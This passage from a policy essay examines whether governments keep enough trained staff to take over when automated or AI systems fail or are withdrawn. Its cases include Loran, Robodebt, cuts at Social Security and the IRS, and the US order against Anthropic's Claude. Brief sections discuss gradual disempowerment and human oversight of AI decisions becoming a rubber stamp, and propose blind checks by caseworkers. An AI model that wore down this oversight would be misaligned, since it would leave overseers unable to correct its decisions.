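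American officials have since studied the problem at length. The FCC, the US communications regulator, opened an inquiry into alternatives to GPS in March 2025. The Volpe Center, the transport department's research centre, finished testing several companies' systems that June, and its report reached officials in March 2026. *Conservative Groups Push For Ground-Based Navigation Tech* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that conservative and national security groups were still urging the administration that November to support a ground-based backup.

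The most recent sign of progress toward a GPS backup came in October 2026, when a senior Pentagon official mentioned "ground-based GPS" as part of a plan to protect domestic military bases, according to RNT Foundation's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026). He gave no details, so it is unclear whether civilians could use it. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for such backups, thinks a system for both military and civilian use would be best for the country.

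Some of the improvements that made Loran look unnecessary have not arrived. In 2006 Parkinson's panel expected a new GPS ground control system, OCX, to reduce the risk of operator error. The Pentagon cancelled OCX in 2026 after years of delay and began modernising the old system instead. The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented* reports that auditors found the armed services developing separate backups with little coordination. A council that oversees this work can recommend budgets, but each service controls its own money. As with Loran, nobody is clearly responsible for the possible successors.

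Interference has meanwhile become common abroad. About 1,500 flights a day encountered false satellite signals in late 2024, according to NPL's *National Timing Centre R&D end of programme report 2019-2025*, citing OPSGroup. In response, Britain announced £155 million in November 2025 to protect positioning and timing services, including £71 million to begin a national eLoran network (UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*). In May 2026 it added a £6 million contract for a version troops could take abroad, due by April 2028 (UK government's *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming-proof navigation tech*).

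British officials proposed eLoran in October 2023 and aimed for a first service by the start of 2028 and a full one by 2030. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025), a notice to possible suppliers, gives these dates but warns against treating them as firm. Even on this timetable, full service would come about seven years after the proposal. Parkinson's panel had thought the United States could have eLoran working in less than three years, because most of its stations were already standing and upgraded. The two countries' networks differ in size and purpose, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what a government gains by keeping its old sites.

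China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have kept their Loran systems, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). The United States therefore had a choice about closing its own system, even with better satellites available.

### When the backup is a skill

Without eLoran, ships and aircraft that lost GPS would have to fall back on older methods, such as dead reckoning (working out a position from speed, direction and elapsed time) or navigating by buoys, radar or radio beacons. The equipment for these is often still on board, but crews must know how to use it. Parkinson and colleagues reported that some traditional navigation skills had already faded because GPS left crews with fewer chances to practise, and they expected the decline to continue.

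They saw eLoran as a way around the loss of skills caused by GPS. A combined receiver would show eLoran positions on the same screen as GPS and switch to eLoran automatically when GPS failed, so crews would need no extra skill. While GPS was working, the receiver would also use it to correct the eLoran readings. Closing Loran therefore made the country depend more on the skills that GPS was eroding.

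A more reliable main system can make total failure more likely when the backup is human skill. Suppose the main system fails 5% of the time, and people, who often have to take over, succeed in 90% of those cases. Both then fail together 0.5% of the time. Engineers cut the main system's failure rate to 1%, but people now get so little practice that they succeed only 40% of the time when they take over, so both fail together 0.6% of the time. If people had kept their skills, that rate would have fallen to 0.1%.

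Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. When a machine takes over the routine work, the people left to step in when it fails lose the experience they need to do so. The machine may also hand over its hardest cases, which call for more skill than the routine work did. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and Skitka and colleagues (1999) added that people can come to trust a machine even when it is wrong. A navigator may then fail to notice when to take over. This matters especially for spoofing, because a receiver that picks up a false signal still shows a position.

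Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that switching off an AI system does not bring back lost skills. Drawing on research by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018), Frimpong writes that an organisation that withdraws a system may find that it has too few skilled staff, that the unwritten knowledge of how to do the work has gone, and that the remaining staff have lost confidence in their own judgment. Frimpong also distinguishes lost skill from changed procedures. An office can return to its old forms and meetings within weeks and still make worse decisions than before.

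Frimpong's argument is plausible, but his two main examples do little to prove it. Amazon built an experimental tool for rating job applicants between 2014 and 2017 and dropped it because it was biased against women. As Frimpong acknowledges, nobody has published evidence of how it affected recruiters' judgment. His other example is the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry documented lasting harm to about 26,000 wrongly accused families, but that harm does not show that officials had lost the ability to judge claims themselves.

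### Which outdated backups survive?

The older navigation aids still available when Loran closed each served one group, such as beacons for pilots and buoys for ships, and an agency with a clear duty to that group maintained them. Loran was more useful as a backup because it could serve everyone, but this left it without one group to defend it. Whether an outdated backup survives seems to depend more on having an owner whose main job relies on it than on how well it performs.

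It also helps if people can use the backup without much equipment or skill. Shipowners had to buy a new receiver to use eLoran, whereas anyone sailing past can use a buoy. Engineers can sometimes remove the need for skill as well. The US Navy is developing a receiver that can work out a ship's position from the stars, so sailors could use celestial navigation without having to master it. The ship would still need power and a working receiver.

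If people must keep a skill as a backup, they need to practice it while the main system still works. A ship's crew that found its position by hand during one four-hour watch a week would give up the convenience of GPS for about 2% of the time. Because GPS would still be running, the crew could check each answer at once, and a mistake would be unlikely to ground the ship. A crew that had lost the skill when GPS failed would have to relearn it with nothing to correct its errors, and perhaps with nobody left to teach it.

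## How much human capacity do governments keep behind AI systems today?

No government appears to publish how many of its employees could take over the work its AI systems do, or how long they could keep it up. The available evidence is indirect and comes mainly from agencies that had to find people in a hurry, and from a 2026 order requiring American agencies to stop using one company's AI models. Government offices often automate a task so that they can employ fewer people, so the staff who used to do the work may be gone when the system fails, whereas a ship's crew stays on board after GPS takes over the navigation and can still practise the old methods.

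### Robodebt and the removal of human checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which looked for welfare overpayments, is a well-documented case of a government planning to save money by taking people out of a decision. It was not AI in the current sense. The inquiry into it described a set of fixed business rules that was "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

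The inquiry was a Royal Commission, a powerful form of public investigation, which reported in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the report's overview. Before Robodebt, the human services department compared benefit recipients' declared income with tax records. Compliance officers then reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to provide details.

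Robodebt replaced most of this with a letter asking the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, or confirmed the yearly figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from that. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging turns this into A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have earned money while claiming benefits. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and a compliance officer who phoned the employer would have found the mistake.

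The government planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, which would have taken officers 43 years at their old pace. It expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, which depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters and told officers to send callers to the website. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged income.

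The website worked so badly that the department brought in large numbers of people on short-term contracts and through labour-hire firms to deal with enquiries. It found them at short notice, but their cost helped put the promised savings out of reach. They answered questions about the automated debts and did not take over the reviews. At 20,000 a week, there were too many reviews for them to do in the old way.

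Robodebt's faults were public by January 2017, but it continued because ministers chose to defend it, not because the government lacked staff. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that averaging could not prove a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

When a government returns an automated task to people, it may have to do much less of the work, which is sometimes acceptable. The commission thought the 20,000 files that officers reviewed each year before automation had probably contained most of the overpaid money. If so, a team large enough for the old caseload would have been nearly all the fallback the department needed, though it could have handled only a small fraction of the automated caseload.

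The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including more face-to-face help, more social workers, a clear way to challenge automated decisions and a body to audit them. None would require the agency to keep enough trained officers to do the reviews by hand. In November 2023 the minister responsible, Bill Shorten, said the government had created thousands of permanent public service jobs, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). This brought people back to the service four years after income averaging stopped, but his figure does not separate staff who can review a debt from staff who answer phones.

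### Answering phones at Social Security

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, pushed out more than 7,400 employees in 2025. They included 1,387 people who answered the public's calls, according to Nextgov's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones* (2026). The agency had 49,356 employees in April 2026, in a data series that Brookings (2026) traces back to 1967. A union official called the staffing level a 50-year low.

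In the summer of 2025, Frank Bisignano, the head of the Social Security Administration (SSA), was promoting AI assistants on its national phone line. The agency was also moving at least 1,000 field office staff to answer calls, according to Government Executive's *SSA touts service improvements, but reassignments tell a different story* (2025). In early 2026 it reassigned up to 800 more people from units that process claims and support field offices, and then staff from finance, technology and other departments.

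Several of these employees told Nextgov that they had three hours of training and started taking calls the same day. Some had answered phones during a surge several years earlier, but only after months of training and with an experienced operator beside them. Others lacked the equipment or software access they needed. The agency was supposed to send them only simple calls, such as changes of address, but they said harder ones soon arrived, including one from a prisoner who wanted a new card. A senior official said it was "just not true" that staff lacked the necessary training, and a spokesperson said the employees could pass difficult calls to technical staff.

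The Social Security Administration's inspector general found that the agency's published figures were accurate and that its phone service improved in the 2025 financial year. The agency's announcement, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), credits both technology and staffing decisions, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the AI assistants and how much from a thousand extra people on the phones.

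The agency got its human capacity by moving staff from other work, as Swedish hospitals did when they moved nurses into intensive care. It had just cut a backlog of 6 million cases at its processing centres by nearly 20%, and employees expected the backlog to grow again. Some said most callers wanted to know why nobody had dealt with their claims, and that the staff who would normally have done so were now answering the phone.

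### The tax service after losing a quarter of its staff

Bisignano is also chief executive of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS had about 102,000 employees at the start of 2025 and about 74,000 at the end. The *Snapshot Report* (2026) from the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) lists 31,273 departures by January 2026 and about 2,000 new hires, a net cut of 28%.

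*IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (Hussein, 2026) reports that most people received their refunds without much delay in the 2026 tax season, partly thanks to automation. Erin Collins, the independent official who represents taxpayers, had expected trouble. People who needed to speak to somebody did worse. The IRS answered 59% of calls on its main account lines, 34% on its compliance lines and 19% on the line for victims of identity theft. Those victims wait about 20 months for a resolution, though long waits there are not new.

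To prepare for the filing season, the IRS moved almost 1,200 workers into the division that serves taxpayers, according to The Tax Adviser's *TIGTA* (2026). More than 11,000 workers had left that division, so the transfers replaced about one in nine of them.

Software has not made up for the missing examiners so far either. Audits brought in $10 billion in the 2024 financial year and $6.5 billion in 2025, while enforcement and collection staff fell by 27%, according to KBIA's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Bisignano says the IRS uses technology to choose its audits more efficiently. The 35% fall in revenue looks worse because revenue had risen 41% in 2024, from about $7.1 billion in 2023. The 2025 figure was roughly 8% below the 2023 level.

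KBIA also reports that the lost revenue outweighs the savings on staff. This is almost certainly right for the 3,600 tax examiners who left, since each would have to cost nearly $1 million a year for the savings to match the $3.5 billion in lost revenue. The comparison is much closer for all 25,000 or so people who left, since each would have to cost about $140,000. The comparison leaves out taxpayers who become less honest when audits are rare. TIGTA expects the effects of the cuts to become clearer over time.

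The IRS has also lost technical staff, who would have to repair a failed system or install another. Its technology department shrank by 42%, according to FedScoop (2026), but that figure overstates the loss of skills. About 29% of the department's staff left or were cut, and the other 13% moved to the chief operating officer's team, where they may still do similar work.

*Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people that year but that its headcount was mostly unchanged. Roughly as many people must have left as joined. A month later, TIGTA described the headcount as consistent with historical levels but found that rapid cuts had removed many experienced employees, according to *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026). Replacing a retiring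 examiner with a trainee keeps the headcount the same, but the trainee would be much less help if the agency's software failed.

### What an audit of fallback would count

These figures count employees, but they don't measure whether those employees could do a particular task without the software. TIGTA (2026) describes its workforce report as informational only and leaves the effects on the agency's work to a later audit. That audit may not cover fallback either, because an agency can do its work well with AI and still be unable to do it by hand.

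Measuring fallback would take only a few numbers for each task. Suppose an office decides 10,000 benefit claims a week with an AI system and has 60 employees who can each still decide 25 a week by hand. They could handle 1,500 claims a week, or 15% of the total. After four weeks without the system, the office would have 34,000 undecided claims. That might be tolerable if the staff could pick out the most urgent cases, but disastrous if they relied on the AI system to do that.

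The 60 would also need working equipment, access to the records and recent practice. An auditor could check this by asking a sample of them to decide one day's claims without the AI system. A similar exercise at Social Security would probably have shown, before the agency put people on the phones, that they lacked equipment and software access.

### The order to stop using Claude

In February 2026 the US government told its agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government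 defended its order as a national security measure, and Anthropic sued, calling the order unlawful retaliation.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the ban |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally found Anthropic a supply chain risk; the Pentagon then ordered its systems cleared within 180 days |
| March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the government-wide ban while the case continued |
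| 27 August | Lin ruled that the ban was unlawful |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one |

The two courts applied different laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Lin found that this did not fit a company enforcing its contract terms. The law in the Washington case covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted, whatever the motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). As a result, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic, but the ban does not apply across the whole government.

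Outside the Pentagon, the test of working without Claude was brief and patchy. Agencies began to halt their use of it almost at once, but some did nothing or took only interim steps, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. After Lin's March order, staff at the health department and other agencies regained access to Claude and their earlier conversations, according to TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access* (2026). They had been without it for about a month at most. Basic skills such as memo writing rarely fade that quickly, and federal staff had been using these tools for only a few years.

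The Pentagon's withdrawal from Anthropic's products was more thorough. In late July, a government lawyer said the department was still winding down its use and meant to finish by 30 September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*. After the appeals court ruled, a spokesperson confirmed that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

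Hegseth had found an urgent need for immediate action, yet the department gave itself 180 days, which suggests officials thought a sudden stop would do harm or was impossible. If the 180 days ran from 3 March, they ended on 30 August, a month before the date the lawyer gave. The court cases may explain some of the delay.

The Pentagon's statement does not mention what replaced Claude. Lin's ruling left the department free to move to other AI providers, which it most likely did for most of the work. Staff may have gone back to doing some tasks themselves, and the department may have dropped others.

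### Changing supplier and going back to people

A full account of the Pentagon's switch would still reveal little about human fallback, because switching and falling back on staff take very different resources. Suppose an office sends 10,000 letters a week. If AI drafts them and staff spend 3 minutes checking each one, the checking takes 500 hours, or about 14 people working 35 hours. If the staff had to write the letters themselves, at 30 minutes each, the office would need 5,000 hours, or about 143 people.

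The office might need a technical team to spend 2,000 hours testing a new supplier's model and adjusting instructions, after which the same 14 people could carry on. Going back to people would require 129 more trained writers from the first week until the interruption ended, and an office that can change supplier in a month may have no way of finding them.

A second supplier is still useful, especially if one company withdraws a model or narrows what it will do. The Washington judges accepted that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't do some national security work. A rival's model would help in that case, unless the rival imposed the same limits.

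Governments can interrupt supply too. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, saying that users might be able to bypass the models' security restrictions. It lifted the controls a few weeks later, after agreeing on safeguards with the company. Export controls usually affect users abroad most, so a foreign government that had built a service on either model might have needed a substitute for those weeks.

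A second supplier does not help if both suppliers fail for the same reason, such as an outage at a data centre company they both use. The letter-writing office could probably wait out a one-day outage, but an office that approves emergency payments could not. Even the letter-writing office could not wait if a security flaw common to several companies' models kept them switched off for a month.

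## Would human fallback for government AI be cut in the same way?

In an invented example, a benefits agency employs 1,000 caseworkers. They decide 2 million cases a year and cost $80 million, or $40 a case. AI then takes over the work for $4 million a year, or $2 a case. The director wants some people who could take the work back, so the agency keeps 150 caseworkers on staff and in practice. They cost $12 million a year and could decide 300,000 cases a year, 15% of the total.

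### A reserve that costs three times as much as the work

The reserve takes up 75% of the agency's new $16 million budget. If the agency had kept 150 spare people alongside the original 1,000, they would have taken up 13% of its budget. The reserve costs the same in both cases, but the rest of the work now costs much less. California gave up its mobile hospitals for a far smaller saving. A director who drops the reserve caseworkers cuts the budget by three quarters and can report that the cost per case fell from $8 to $2.

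The reserve also covers a smaller share of cases as the AI improves, because agencies make more decisions when each one costs less. The agency might start reviewing every claim five times a year. The same 150 people would then cover 3% of its 10 million cases, and covering 15% again would take 750 people and $60 million.

If the agency needs the reserve in 1% of years, the reserve must prevent a loss of more than $1.2 billion each time to be worth its cost. If the AI were unavailable for three months, the staff could decide 75,000 cases, so each decision would have to prevent more than $16,000 of harm. A decision could plausibly prevent that much harm for a family about to lose its home, but not for someone changing their address. If the chance of needing the reserve is 5% a year, the loss needs to exceed only $240 million, but nobody has a good estimate of that chance.

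The staff do some useful work in calm years, since they practise on real claims. But AI would have decided the same 300,000 cases for $600,000, so the agency recovers only 5% of what it spends on the staff. All of this depends on the AI being very cheap. If it cost $40 million, the reserve would be 23% of the budget and attract much less attention.

Some agencies may lose the staff who could take over from AI before anyone proposes keeping them in reserve. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) notes that American agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI while the federal government was reducing its expert workforce.

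### Two models of lost ability

The example assumes that 150 people in steady practice keep their skill. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model what happens to people who hand most of their work to AI. They track human capability, H, and the share of work that people delegate, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

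The first part is learning, at a rate α, which depends on how much work people still do themselves and how much skill they already have. The small number ε allows learning to start from zero skill. The second part is forgetting, at a rate β, which grows with delegation. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own, and when others around them delegate. People who lose skill therefore delegate more, which makes them lose more skill.

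Park and colleagues simulated 100 people. Capability stayed above 0.8 as long as K was below 0.8, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.9. They call the sharp drop near 0.85 a critical threshold, but warn that it is a hypothesis drawn from their equations, not an observed fact. By their conversion of test scores, leading AI models had passed 0.85 by 2024, so if the threshold is real, a collapse in capability should soon show up in the professions that use AI most.

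They then required the simulated people to do some tasks without AI, with K at 0.9.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Human capability |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The 20% rule preserves 92% more capability than no rule, as Park and colleagues emphasise, but the resulting 0.305 is still well below 0.5, the level they treat as resilient. Only the 40% rule reaches that level. In the benefits agency, deciding 40% of cases by hand would take 400 caseworkers and $32 million a year, eight times the cost of having the AI decide every case.

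These results apply when everyone delegates most of their work. For a separate team that does all its work by hand, D is zero, and capability rises towards 1 under the same equation. The model therefore gives some support to concentrating practice in a small group.

Its account of recovery is less convincing. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but elsewhere they put recovery at 28 to 78 time units. They infer slow recovery from the speed of learning when almost no skill is left, which suggests a timescale of 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01. But learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation with no delegation shows that people would get from nothing to half of full capability in about 4.6/α, roughly 20 times faster. The number of years depends on α, which nobody has measured for caseworkers. Park and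 colleagues estimated it from school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation, but scores change for many other reasons.

A second model is closer to the subject of budgets. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments focus on visible crises and neglect prevention, lose the experts who could do the preventive work, and then hand more decisions to AI. In the model, an institution loses 8% of its human capacity a year if it delegates everything, and another 9% if it leaves that capacity unused. At the combined rate of 17% a year, half is gone in under four years.

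The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. Sahoo reports that capacity passes a point of no return under every set of assumptions tested, but the tests varied only how fast capacity is lost, which moved the date to anywhere from 8 to 50 years after the start. The decay rates also have little visible support. For a loss of 10% to 20% of cognitive skill a month, Sahoo cites a 2009 article titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", and for the ability lost when staff change roles, a paper on superintelligence and corporate capitalism. As a historical check, Sahoo gives American spending on prevention in 2007 as $150 billion, or 86% of the federal budget. That implies a total budget of about $174 billion, but the real one was in the trillions.

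The model's dates therefore deserve no weight. Sahoo also proposes requiring a supermajority to change budgets for long-term capacity. That proposal doesn't depend on the model, because Finland's supply fund and the Swiss compulsory stocks are better evidence for it.

### Pressure from outside the agency

Governments, like agency directors, have reasons to let the skills lapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI gives a government cheaper administrators who work around the clock and do not challenge authority out of personal conviction. Governments also face pressure to adopt AI when rival states do.

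Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI looks likely to take over, well before it does. The benefits agency might then struggle to fill its 150 posts, because few young people would choose a career as a standby caseworker. Their argument is theoretical, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled before AI could decide claims well, caseworkers would keep their jobs because the agency would still need them to decide claims.

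The $1.2 billion calculation leaves out the value of having human officials who can question or refuse an order, and the value to a country of being able to change its mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. By that definition, a government that could rebuild its staff in a year or two is dependent on AI but not permanently disempowered.

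Voters might defend such a capacity if they knew it was at risk. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe dependency as delegation that a government can no longer revoke because it has lost its own expertise. They showed 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Respondents who read that AI did routine work well trusted the government more than those who read about human officials (3.71 against 3.21). When the description added that the state would come to depend on AI and lose its own capacity, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the average sense of lost control was 5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.14 for human officials.

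This resembles the surveys on disaster preparation, in which people cared about prevention once somebody had told them about it. An agency will advertise its faster decisions but has little reason to mention the staff it no longer employs. Wuttke and colleagues found that most respondents wanted less AI after reading about the risks, but they did not ask anyone to pay for a reserve.

### Where the comparison with stockpiles weakens

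A government can buy masks with emergency money and then neglect them for a few years. But fallback staff lose their skills without practice, so the agency has to pay almost the full cost of keeping them every year. Once it stops paying, they find other jobs within months.

A government may also need fallback because it decides to stop using a system that still works. The Dutch tax authority's fraud algorithm was discredited without breaking down, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Making an AI system more reliable does little to prevent this kind of withdrawal. A government that chooses to withdraw a system can often give itself time, as the Pentagon did when it gave up Claude, and use that time to hire and train staff. But it may need more staff than before, because they have to review the system's old decisions as well as new claims. Frimpong reports that by 2021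 fewer than half of the recognised Dutch victims had received compensation. He proposes a checklist for withdrawing AI that includes preserving a record of the decisions it influenced.

A reserve of caseworkers affects whether a government ever uses it, because an agency with nobody to take the work back will hesitate to switch off an AI system it distrusts. This differs from a reserve of masks, which has no effect on whether an epidemic begins. Suppose officials have good reason to withdraw the AI once in 20 years, but without reserve staff they do so only one time in five. Withdrawals then happen once a century, which makes cutting the reserve look justified. An analyst who relies on that record will put the yearly chance of needing the reserve at 1% instead of 5%, and conclude that it must avoid a loss of $1.2 billion to be worth keeping, when $240 million would be enough.

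Officials may also rely on the AI's own output to judge whether it is working. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Ben Green's argument that human oversight of government algorithms works in practice as a rubber stamp. Kulveit and colleagues expect reviews of AI decisions to rely on more AI. One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. A 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that this reduced overreliance, although people preferred and trusted the designs that did not require it.

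The benefits agency could fix this cheaply by having caseworkers decide a random 1,000 cases a month without seeing the AI's answers. If the AI normally gets 2% of cases wrong, they should find about 20 errors a month. If that rate doubles, they should find about 40, far more than chance would explain. Deciding these 12,000 cases a year would take six people and cost $480,000. A second person would need to settle cases where the caseworker and the AI disagree, since caseworkers make mistakes too. The sample would also miss a fault that harms only a small group, because a group that makes up 0.5% of claimants would have only about five cases in it each month. The agency would have to check such groups separately.

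### The case against keeping people in reserve

A second AI supplier looks like a better purchase than human fallback. The agency could run another company's system on every case for $4 million, or on a tenth of them for $400,000 to keep it ready. In an outage, the second system could take over all the work, whereas 150 people would cover 15% of it for $12 million.

A second supplier can fail for the same reason as the first. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that reliance on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure. Suppose that 30% of the events that stop the first system also stop the second, including court rulings or public anger directed at AI decisions in general. People are then needed in only 0.3% of years, and to be worth keeping, the reserve has to avoid a loss of $4 billion each time. The second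 supplier handles the easier failures, which makes the human reserve harder to justify even though the remaining failures may be the worst.

Falling back on people could also do more harm than keeping a faulty AI running. Suppose a fault raises the AI's error rate to 10%, so that it gets about 3,850 of the agency's roughly 38,500 weekly cases wrong. The 150 caseworkers can decide about 5,800 cases a week. If they get 8% wrong, they make only about 460 errors, but nearly 32,700 people are left waiting. Stopping the AI is then better only if a week's wait does less than about a tenth as much harm as a wrong decision. A week's wait does almost no harm for a debt notice but could do a lot for a first benefit payment. The agency may instead be able to stop raising debts and keep paying existing claimants what they already receive. That takes very few staff, and an agency could plan it in advance.

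AI might make it cheaper to train people when the need arises. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) mentions patient tutoring among AI's benefits, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI could give junior staff templates and withdraw the help as they improve. If training a caseworker took three months instead of nine, there would be less reason to keep 150 people ready. But an AI tutor is no use if every system is down, and staff trained by AI may not reassure a public that distrusts AI in general. Somebody also has to know enough to notice when the tutor is wrong.

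Few people on either side want humans to do everything. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) argues that abilities should be divided appropriately between people and AI, and that the abilities people need depend on whether they have to interpret, challenge, supervise or recover from what the system does. On that view, the agency should decide which of these tasks it needs people to do before it decides how many to keep.

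### Would the usual protections work?

Swedish law protected the country's oil stocks by fixing their quantity, but nothing protected its food stocks. For human fallback, the choice of quantity matters more. If the law required 150 caseworkers, the share of cases they could handle would fall from 15% to 3% without anyone breaking the law. If it required enough staff for 15% of cases, compliance would become very expensive. A better rule would require a result, such as deciding the most urgent 10,000 claims within a month without AI. The 150 caseworkers could decide about 25,000 claims in that time.

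**Money from outside the yearly budget** is harder to arrange for human fallback than it was in Finland, which used a fuel levy. A 30% charge on the agency's AI spending would raise $1.2 million, but only half that if the price of AI halved. A charge of 60 cents a case would raise the same amount at first, and the revenue would grow with the caseload, although inflation would reduce its value.

**Private ownership** kept parliament from cutting Switzerland's reserve stocks. The nearest equivalent would be to make the AI supplier employ the caseworkers. But if the supplier went bankrupt, the agency would lose both the AI and its human backup. The supplier would also have little incentive to make it easy for the agency to leave.

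**Rotation through daily use** is closest to an existing proposal. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally sending people tasks that AI would otherwise do, so that they keep their skills, and giving each junior tasks just beyond their current ability. They describe the cost as minor. That is true for Swiss rice, but the agency would pay $40 for a person to handle a case that AI handles for $2. Sending 1% of cases to people would occupy ten caseworkers and cost $800,000, a fifth of the AI bill.

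Exercises work better for human fallback than for almost any other reserve. If the agency switched off the AI for a week, the 150 caseworkers would leave about 32,700 cases undecided, and the AI could clear them afterwards for about $65,000. The agency could limit the exercise to claims that can wait.

An outside checker who tested a sample of staff would have to mark the answers without relying on the AI, so the checker would also need people with the skill being tested.

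Automation weakens **an organised constituency** more than it weakens any other protection. For example, a union that once represented 1,000 caseworkers would represent 150, and the AI supplier would have an incentive to sell the agency a second licence instead of supporting human fallback. The remaining staff would still defend their jobs but, like the Swiss coffee importers, they would do so whether or not the reserve was useful.

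### A full reserve or a small core

The agency could keep 15 people instead of 150. They would cost $1.2 million a year and could decide only 1.5% of cases, so they would be almost useless in a sudden outage. They would check the AI, maintain the manuals and software for working by hand, and train others. If the chance of needing them is 1% a year, they are worth keeping if they would avoid a loss of at least $120 million when needed.

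The smaller group's delay depends on how quickly it can train recruits. Suppose each experienced person can train ten recruits in six months, and the recruits can then train others. A core of 15 becomes 165 after six months and can reach 1,000 after a year, while a reserve of 150 reaches 1,000 in six months. The larger reserve saves six months and covers more cases in the meantime, but it costs $10.8 million more a year, which is worthwhile only if those gains are worth more than $1.08 billion. These training times are optimistic, because the agency may not find enough recruits, and those with only six months' experience may teach badly. Still, an agency with no core would have to find its first instructors before it could begin training anyone.

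The core is the better purchase for work that can wait or that a simple default can cover. It is a poor choice for emergency payments or police dispatch, where most of the harm would come in the first few days. For those services, the agency needs enough trained people to handle urgent cases from the start, and probably a second supplier.

Yao objects to confining the ability to explain, challenge and revise decisions to a small group of experts, and wants it spread among the people affected, the staff who serve them and public bodies. A country can have a few people who understand benefit decisions while claimants have no usable way to get reasons or a remedy, and the officials they deal with can only repeat what the system decided. A core of fifteen specialists in one office would not spread the ability that widely, and could be ended by a few resignations.

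Human appeals could meet part of this objection. Suppose claimants challenge 1% of the 2 million decisions, and each appeal takes as long as five ordinary cases. The agency would need 50 appeals officers, at $4 million a year. That is as much as the AI costs, but claimants would use the officers every day, so the officers would have defenders that an idle reserve lacks. They would also see many of the cases the AI got wrong, and could teach recruits how to decide claims.

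Appeals differ from routine claims, so the officers would still need to handle some routine claims to stay in practice. They would also have to reach their own decisions before seeing the AI's. If they were later given an AI assistant to shorten the queue, the agency could lose its fallback while still employing all 50 officers.
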